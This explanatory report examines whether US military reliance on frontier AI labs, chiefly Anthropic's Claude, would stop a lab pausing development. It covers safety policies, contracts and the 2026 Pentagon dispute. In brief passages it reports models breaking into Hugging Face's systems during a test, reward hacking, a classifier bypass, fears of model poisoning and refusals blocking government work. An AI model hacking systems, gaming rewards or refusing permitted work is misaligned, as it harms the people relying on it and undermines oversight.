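# Would national security dependence stop a frontier AI lab from pausing development?

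## What a pause is and how governments came to rely on AI labs

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish policies called safety frameworks. These list dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, along with the safeguards each one requires and what the lab will do if those safeguards are missing. One possible response is to pause, either by not training the next model or by not releasing a finished one. Since 2024, labs have supplied models to the US military and intelligence agencies, which use them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

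Some people argue that a lab cannot pause development once soldiers and analysts depend on its models. In their view, the government would not tolerate a pause, and a lab that knows this would not attempt one, whatever its framework promises. If they are right, voluntary pauses will fail for exactly the labs with the most capable models, and legislators will have to impose pauses themselves. If they are wrong, the argument gives labs an unjustified excuse to continue development.

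### Three kinds of pause

The word "pause" covers at least three different acts, with different consequences for a government that uses the lab's models.

In a *training halt*, a lab stops training a more capable model or does not start. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week stop to one stage of training on the latest models the company meant to deploy. Its largest planned run of that stage was still on hold when the account came out on August 18. A postponed start also counts, such as Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to the first stage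 of training its next model, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

In a *release hold*, a lab finishes a model but withholds it from some or all customers. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, from the public. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), about 40 selected organizations had access at first, and about 150, including NATO, had it by June.

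A *withdrawal* takes a model already in use out of service. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer, three days after launching them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US export control order barred all foreign nationals from the models, and the only way to comply immediately was to cut everyone off. Access returned on July 1. The example is imperfect because the government ordered the shutdown and the lab objected, but it shows how abrupt a withdrawal can be. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day.

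Public debate often fails to distinguish these acts. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for labs to stop together, has a developer pause "certain research and development activities" each time a model fails a set of safety tests, and resume once it meets safety thresholds. Labs now prefer the word "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that pacing means companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The length of a pause also matters. A government might barely notice a two-week pause but object strongly to one with no end date, and the argument about dependence is much more plausible for open-ended pauses.

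### How a lab trains, releases and updates a model

Training begins with pretraining. Engineers feed a neural network an enormous body of text and other data, using a data center full of specialized chips, and adjust it until it predicts that material well. The result is a set of weights, a very large file of numbers that determines how the model responds. The next stage is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI stopped for two weeks. The model attempts tasks by trial and error and earns a reward for success. A known weakness of this method is that a model can learn to collect the reward in ways its trainers never intended, such as cheating on a test (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The lab then tests the model for dangerous capabilities, adds safeguards and decides who gets access to it.

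To release the model, the lab or a cloud company copies the weights onto servers that answer customers' requests. Answering requests involves no further training, so if a lab stopped every training run tomorrow, the servers could keep answering with the same weights, and a military analyst using the model would see no change. Withdrawing a model acts on the servers directly, so its effect is immediate. A lab can still withdraw some models and keep others running, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

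"Updating" a model can mean changing the systems around it or replacing it with a successor. The June shutdown ended with the first kind of update. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained a better classifier, which stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A lab could do this kind of work for a government customer during a training halt, though the halt would delay the model's successor.

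In practice the two are less separate, because the same people work on both. Nolan notes that, starting in April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that product teams stopped developing new features. Customers kept the models they had but waited longer for improvements.

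### How the reliance grew

The US military's dependence on a frontier lab began with Anthropic and its model family, Claude. In a statement on its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic dates its support for American forces on classified networks to June 2024. The Fudan analysis puts the first authorization a year later, with the defense contract of July 2025, but the company's own date is better evidence. Anthropic was the only lab doing such work for a short time at most. Microsoft launched an isolated version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence work in 2024, according to the news article *Anthropic releases custom AI chatbot for classified spy work*. The article also reports that Anthropic partnered with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, in November 2024.

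Claude reached the military's classified systems through Palantir's software. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers only. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national security customers* (2025) reported that agencies were already running them in classified environments. They refuse less often than the commercial models when a user gives them classified material, and they handle intelligence and defense documents better. A customer that replaces them has to find a rival model with the same adaptations.

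The next month, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, broadened its pool of AI suppliers by signing contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) described the work as developing AI workflows for key national security missions. The contract papers came out a year later, after The Intercept sued for them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that each deal was worth up to $200 million and paid for prototypes in areas from logistics and military intelligence to "warfighting". All four agreements also provided for a two-way exchange of information with the department.

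This was not much money for the labs. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* put the contract's ceiling at $200 million and Anthropic's annual revenue at $14 billion, so even if the department spent the full amount in one year, it would be less than 2% of the company's revenue. The department could not easily stop using Claude. Because Anthropic could do without the department's fees, any pressure on the company would have to come from something other than the contract.

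The military had contracts with four AI labs at the start of 2026, but the labs were not yet interchangeable suppliers. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available on unclassified systems, while Claude was the only model on classified ones. In his February *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the ways classified users applied Claude "mission-critical" and listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning, cyber operations "and more".

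In January 2026 the US military used Claude during the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. Afterwards Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic has called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, took it as a warning that a supplier might cut off access, or that a refusal built into the model might be triggered during the next operation. Michael recalled telling Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and said the leadership was alarmed at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

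The department had only one model on its classified networks, although its written policy already called for components that the military could replace quickly. On January 9, Hegseth had signed a memorandum to senior leaders and combatant commanders ordering an "AI-first" force. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) quotes the memorandum's requirement for system designs that allow "component replacement at commercial velocity".

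That has changed since the department broke with Anthropic in February over limits on military use. On May 1 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put AI on classified networks, and it added Oracle later that day. The announcement, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists preventing "AI vendor lock" as an aim. It also reports that over 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, in five months. The department has somewhat less choice than the list of eight suggests, because several of the firms mainly sell chips or cloud computing, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some were still finalizing their contracts.

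Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude by September 10 and that the department expected to finish that month. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that users of Maven, the military system that Palantir runs, now had ChatGPT and Grok. Vincent (2026) also reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the two models had joined Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August. Michael said the earlier reliance on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

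### The argument in four premises

Laid out in steps, the case that dependence prevents a pause looks like this:

1. The government relies on the lab's model for military or intelligence work.
2. A pause would harm that work.
3. The government can stop the pause, or punish the lab for it.
4. The lab knows this, and so will not pause.

The history above supports the first premise, which held for Anthropic in particular in early 2026. A senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, and another said that rival models were "just behind" for specialized government uses. But with several suppliers on classified networks, the government relies less on each lab and more on the labs as a group. A pause by one lab then does less damage because the others can fill in, which they couldn't do if all the labs paused together, as many safety advocates want.

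Whether a pause does harm depends on what kind it is. A withdrawal interrupts work in progress. A training halt leaves the current model running, so it does harm only if that model falls behind. Michael had this worry about troops stuck with a single supplier whose model "hadn't kept up with the frontier". A release hold may not harm the government if it is among the customers who still get the model. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that invites labs to give the government confidential access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

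As for the third premise, officials have threatened labs. Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against labs that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. But the power to punish a lab is different from the power to keep its model running or make it train a new one. Some punishments, such as barring a lab as a supplier, would also deprive the government of the model it depends on. In February, by Amodei's account, the department threatened both to exclude Anthropic as a security risk and to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treats Claude as a danger and the second treats it as essential.

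The last premise is a prediction about the lab, and it requires more than the other three because the lab must expect a penalty large enough to outweigh its reasons for pausing. Those reasons could include the fear of losing control of its own model. Labs also have commercial reasons not to pause, since customers may leave for a competitor's better model. These would exist even if the military had never used Claude, so a lab's decision not to pause is weak evidence that dependence stopped it. It would be more informative if a lab paused despite its defense work.

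Few people state all four steps. Rob Enderle, a technology consultant quoted in the Fudan analysis, comes close. He says that economic incentives and national security requirements keep the main actors from slowing down voluntarily. Others reach a similar conclusion from rivalry between states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments see AI as a route to military dominance and that voluntary industry pauses "cannot change this reality". Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that in September 2026 President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, treating AI as a contest with China. Rivalry would give a government reason to oppose a training halt even if its military used no AI, so evidence for the rivalry argument does not automatically support the dependence argument.

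Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw OpenAI's summer pause as a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that pacing is about labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they must. Toner was not answering the dependence argument, but OpenAI stopped training for two weeks some months after it had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. That counts against the fourth premise, at least for short training halts.

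In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In February Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms under open threat. But that refusal concerned how the military might use Claude, and he offered to keep the models available for as long as a handover required. The offer ruled out an abrupt withdrawal, the kind of pause that would have hurt the Pentagon most.

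OpenAI has questioned whether labs should make the decision. In June 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted its view that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules. A lab that holds this view might wait for the government's consent before a long pause, even without a threat.

The table below lists the possible losses from each kind of pause, assuming that a government uses the lab's current model and has no substitute ready.

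| Kind of pause | Lost at once | Lost within months | Lost only relative to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt | Nothing; the current model keeps running | The expected successor, and perhaps some improvements to the current model | Part of any lead, if other countries' labs keep training |
| Release hold | Nothing already in use | The new model's abilities, unless the government has special access | Part of any lead, if rivals put comparable models to use first |
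| Withdrawal | All work that runs on the model | Time and money spent on moving to another model and testing it | Ground lost while rivals' systems keep working |

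## What labs have promised about pausing

Labs have promised less about pausing than people often assume. Anthropic is the most useful case because it published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and was the first frontier lab the US military came to depend on. For more than two years, the policy included a pledge to stop training and releasing models if the company's safeguards fell behind. Anthropic removed the pledge on February 24, 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. It kept a narrower commitment to delay, which depends on what its competitors are doing.

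### The pledge and its exceptions

Anthropic's original policy made if-then commitments that matched dangerous capabilities to increasingly strict sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, called for classifiers that block dangerous requests and for stronger protection against theft of a model's weights. If Anthropic could not put the next set of safeguards in place before its models reached the matching capability, it would pause. The company left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it could not yet tell what such models would need.

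Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable. Under the second version of the policy, Anthropic could deploy or store a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had added the ASL-3 safeguards and confirmed that the model needed nothing stricter. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not add immediately, the company promised to act promptly. In principle, that could have affected a model already in use, including one that a government relied on.

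The pledge always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for global catastrophe. In October 2024 it replaced this with a much broader condition. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk. The clause was in a footnote, but Williams and Freund point out that it made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle.

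The pledge came closest to a real test in May 2025, when Anthropic turned on ASL-3 safeguards for the models that needed them. The company had built its classifiers in time, so it did not have to pause. It also made the standard easier to meet that month. Version 2.2 expanded the list of attackers that ASL-3 security did not have to stop to include all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing it. That reasoning may well be correct, but the change also shows how easily a lab can adjust a requirement it wrote itself.

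In early 2026, Anthropic's models were approaching the next threshold, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to describe the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On February 10, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed both the threshold and the obligation in version 3.0 of the policy.

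### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but gave up the pledge in advance because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

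In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) also describes practical difficulties. Tests of dangerous capabilities had given ambiguous results. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Federal policy had moved toward competitiveness and growth, and the later safeguards looked very hard for one company to achieve. For example, Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. The lab would probably need the government's help too, then, to protect its most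 dangerous models from foreign spies.

An executive told TIME, in remarks quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Williams and Freund report another justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

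Version 3.0 came out on the same day that Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei about the limits on military use of Claude. The timing is the only evidence that Anthropic dropped the pledge to placate the Pentagon, and the difficulty of ruling out the research threshold explains it better. Anthropic's published reasons do not include the dispute. Dropping the pledge also would not have given the Pentagon the freer use of Claude it wanted, because Anthropic handles that through a separate usage policy, while the Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risk. Version 3.0 came with a safety roadmap and a first report on the risks of Anthropic's models, which would have been hard to put together in response to a sudden demand.

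Part of Anthropic's stated reasoning was that the government had failed to regulate the company's rivals. That problem is different from dependence, and a law that bound every lab would do much to solve it.

### Was the old pledge binding?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks critics have misunderstood what Anthropic gave up. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making commitments it could not later abandon.

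Some people got that impression directly from the company's staff. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled talking to Anthropic employees about whether the company had promised not to push AI capabilities forward. In almost every conversation, the employees contrasted any such vague promise with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they called an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic abandoned several commitments, including a promise not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He also asks whether the company benefited from people who had acted on its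 promises.

Karnofsky is right about the policy's text. The policy was voluntary, Anthropic could amend it, and from October 2024 a rival's behavior could excuse the company from its strictest requirements. But a pledge can constrain a company even if the company can get out of it, because doing so is embarrassing. Williams and Freund argue that under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Under the new one, Anthropic can publicly report that the risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway, and they expect that to provoke a much weaker reaction.

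Even so, they were less worried than other critics about losing the pledge, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and honored it, which by its own account would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could have dropped the pledge openly and published more about its risks. They prefer the last option, which is roughly what Anthropic did, but they remain unhappy that it sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

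Williams and Freund reached their view about the pledge without mentioning military customers. If they are right, the dependence argument's conclusion that Anthropic would not pause is correct, at least for the pauses its old policy required, but dependence is not the reason.

### When Anthropic must still delay

The remaining duties are in Appendix A of version 3.0, under the heading "Commitments Related to Competitors". They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic at first defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. The table lists the three situations in the appendix and a fourth that the appendix does not cover.

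| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
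| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind, and Anthropic lacks strong evidence that the competitor is safe | Nothing that requires a delay |

The fourth situation may be the most common one in a close race. The duty in the second row applies only with strong evidence about *every* relevant competitor, so a single careless or secretive lab is enough to remove it. Uncertainty generally favors continuing. If Anthropic cannot tell how close its rivals are, it lacks the clear evidence that the first row requires. The company acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to be sure which situation applies.

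The duty in the first row also weakens as Anthropic carries it out, because rivals keep working during the delay. Suppose that Anthropic has a highly capable model, its nearest rival is nine months behind, and the safety work needed for a strong argument will take twelve months. Anthropic does not define a "significant" lead, so suppose it means three months or more. Six months into the delay, the rival is three months behind. Soon afterwards, Anthropic can conclude that its lead is no longer significant, which ends the duty with about half of the safety work done.

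In general, if *L* is the lead, *s* is the smallest lead that counts as significant and *w* is the time the safety work takes, the duty lasts for the shorter of *w* and *L* − *s*. In the example, *L* − *s* is six months, so Anthropic could finish four months of safety work and still have a lead of five months. If the rival were two months closer than Anthropic had thought, the duty would last at most four months instead of six. When it ends, Anthropic might still have to match the rival's safeguards under the second row, but only if the rival, and any others close to such a model, had strong ones.

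Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, he writes. On his estimate, the duty in the first row would always run out before the safety work was done. The duty is more useful for problems that a few months of work can fix, such as a weak classifier or poor security.

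Under the appendix, Anthropic's duty to delay is strongest when no competitor is close to a comparable model. So if Anthropic ever has to keep this promise, it will probably be when a government that depends on it has no good substitute for the delayed model, and officials therefore have the most reason to object. A pause would affect the government much less if several labs were level, but Anthropic would also be less likely to have to pause.

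### Whether the duty applies now

Anthropic has revised version 3 several times. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, effective July 8, as current when it updated its policy page on December 2. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the company's duty to delay when it leads but defines "highly capable" more precisely. The definition is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is automating much of the research.

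Doubling the rate is a demanding test because gains compound. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring two normal years of progress, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic now thinks it has met this test. In a November 10 filing for its stock market listing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The nonprofit evaluator METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the models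 of July 15 had already met the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate, just short of double. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the company had not met the threshold by then.

The determination probably satisfies the first half of the condition for a delay, since Anthropic expects to have such a model. The second half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The filing, as Zinner quotes it, is about Anthropic's own progress, and the company told investors only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Anthropic would find it hard to show a clear lead, since OpenAI is also at the frontier.

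### Who decides, and the freedom to pause

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. But if their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, they need the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. In that case, Anthropic must also report how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. The officer also reviews major contracts against the company's scaling policy, which the board can change after consulting the trust. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Customers, including the government, have no formal role.

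Readers of version 3.0 wondered whether Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it. In version 3.1, effective April 2, Anthropic clarified that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, and said this had always been true. In version 3.4, it goes slightly further, writing that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in situations that Appendix A does not cover. Amodei made a similar promise in November, when he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but he named no test that would show when the company had reached that belief.

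This freedom lets the company respond to dangers nobody anticipated when writing the policy and pause briefly without first proving that it has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model in November, Amodei said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

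But discretion also leaves a lab more exposed to pressure. An executive who pauses under a published rule can tell an angry official that the company committed itself years ago and that breaking the commitment would be a scandal. Without such a rule, the executive has to defend the pause to an official who knows the company could choose otherwise. Anthropic gave up some of this protection when it removed its unilateral pledge. It is hard to say how much, because officials could also have used the old exception for competitors to argue against a pause.

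### Other labs

Anthropic's framework has influenced the rest of the industry. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so. Williams and Freund worry that other labs will now cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments, particularly on pausing deployment, without publishing more about their risks in return.

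OpenAI's two-week halt in the summer of 2026 is some evidence against that fear, since it came months after Anthropic dropped its pledge. But lab leaders have been doubtful about longer pauses. Around the time of version 3.0, Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no single company could slow development without regulation.

Regulators in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require safety frameworks from frontier developers. Anthropic meets those requirements through separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic's October roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on the speed of AI research, in addition to safeguards for individual models.

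## What a government system needs from the lab that built its model

Anthropic's policy leaves the company free to pause, and military systems on the Pentagon's classified networks would keep running if it did. Once the military has installed Claude there, the model works without Anthropic, and the company has no technical means of switching it off. A pause would be hard to defend if those systems failed as soon as the lab stopped work. The military still needs the lab to fix the model's faults and supply the next one, and that need grows the longer a pause lasts.

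### How Claude runs on a classified network

The clearest account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts of Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Anthropic trains the model and provides it to the department or to one of its main contractors. After that, others run it. Palantir hosts Claude inside secure military networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

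The department and outside cloud companies test a new model before it goes into use. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its behavior with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. The department decides whether and when to deploy the model.

A deployed model's weights stay the same, so it does not get worse with age. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change the model, the lab has to train a replacement, and the department has to test that one too. Someone else would have to install even a better classifier, like the one Anthropic trained for Fable 5 in June, because Anthropic cannot operate the filters or monitoring tools on these networks.

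Anthropic also cannot read the department's prompts. Instead of the commercial version's real-time safeguards, Claude Gov has only a monitoring tool that gives prompts a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the tool cannot block anything. The company's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare therefore rested only on the contract, and Anthropic might never have known if the department had broken it.

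Some of a lab's help comes from engineers it places with the customer. Michael acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, and Ma reports that rival labs had been less aggressive than Anthropic about placing engineers with customers. Anthropic engineers with security clearances can work on a deployed model only if the department gives them access and oversees their work. Anthropic could halt training without recalling them.

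Other labs may keep more control over their models. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer." Lin describes a leaked message to staff in which Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater." A lab that runs part of the live system itself can interrupt the service more easily than Anthropic can.

### The "kill switch" dispute

In a memorandum of March 2, 2026, Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. On a podcast that week, he raised the possibility that a rogue developer could "poison the model" by training it to make things up or ignore instructions.

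In Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on April 22 with the federal appeals court in Washington, the company's lawyers answered that it had "no back door or remote kill switch". They wrote that its staff could not log in to a Pentagon system to change or disable a running model, and that it could not push out changes without the Pentagon's approval. Anthropic had also offered contract language giving up any veto over military operations. The lawyers added that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms, since refusing them in public would probably end its access.

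The government later backed away from the claim about remote access. By the time of Lin's ruling in August, it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model with opaque inner workings. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, because the company might hide a flaw in a future model. Lin pointed out that the department tests each model and controls when to deploy it.

Much of the technical evidence came from Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of public sector at Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. But the government offered nothing to rebut that evidence, and it relied on Ramasamy's statement when describing the department's own tests, so Anthropic has the better case on remote shutdown.

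Michael also worried about refusals, and this concern was better founded. In September 2026, a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld the Department of War's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin describes a 2025 case in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to solve the problem.

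A model can refuse a request without anyone at the lab intervening, usually because of training done long before. The customer may not discover the problem until someone urgently needs an answer. Testing makes this less likely but cannot cover every situation. Michael told DefenseScoop that the department wanted guardrails "tuned for military applications" (*Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI*). Much of that tuning would be hard for anyone but the lab to do, so a pause that covered even small repairs would leave the military with whatever refusals the model already had.

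A contract can also interrupt an operation even if the lab has no technical control over it. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the company's limits. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving operations. If Michael's account is accurate, the department might have had to wait for an answer in the middle of a fight to comply with its contract, even though Anthropic could not have enforced the limit.

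Another part of the appeals court's reasoning does bear on a training halt. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority answered the point about the kill switch by reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior through training in each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this reasoning, Anthropic may be unable to interfere with the installed model, but a military that wants up-to-date AI has to keep returning to the company for new versions.

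On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's (2026) summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Who can stop work under a contract

The right to stop work under federal contracts belongs mostly to the government. Anthropic listed the department's ordinary powers in its brief to show that officials had milder options than labeling the company a security risk. An agency can end a contract when doing so is in the government's interest (termination for convenience) or when the supplier breaks the terms (termination for cause). It can also order work to stop, direct changes within a contract's general scope, negotiate with a main contractor to remove a subcontractor, or decline to give a supplier new work. After the break with Anthropic, the National Nuclear Security Administration,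 part of the Department of Energy, sent the company stop-work orders.

Unlike the government, a supplier normally cannot end a contract just because it would prefer to stop. If it fails to deliver what it promised, the government can terminate for cause and may seek compensation. A lab that wants the freedom to pause therefore has to limit what it promises or negotiate an exception.

Whether a lab can pause without breaching its contract depends largely on how the contract defines the product. If the lab agrees to supply one named model for two years, it can stop training new models the next day. If it agrees to supply its latest public model, it can still stop training or hold back a release, because the customer already has the latest public model. But if it promises a better model by a particular date, a pause could put it in breach.

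Anthropic also supplied Claude through partners such as Palantir. The department used the model on these companies' platforms, and the companies agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. A partner may owe the military uninterrupted service even if the lab has made no such promise to the government. If the lab stopped supplying models, the partner would have to find a replacement or explain the gap to the Pentagon.

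In his January memorandum, Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to work with suppliers to put their latest models into use within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. The target encourages the military to plan around a steady supply of new models. But the 30 days start only when a lab releases a model, so the target doesn't require a lab to train or release anything. A lab would cause a problem if it released a model to the public but withheld it from the military.

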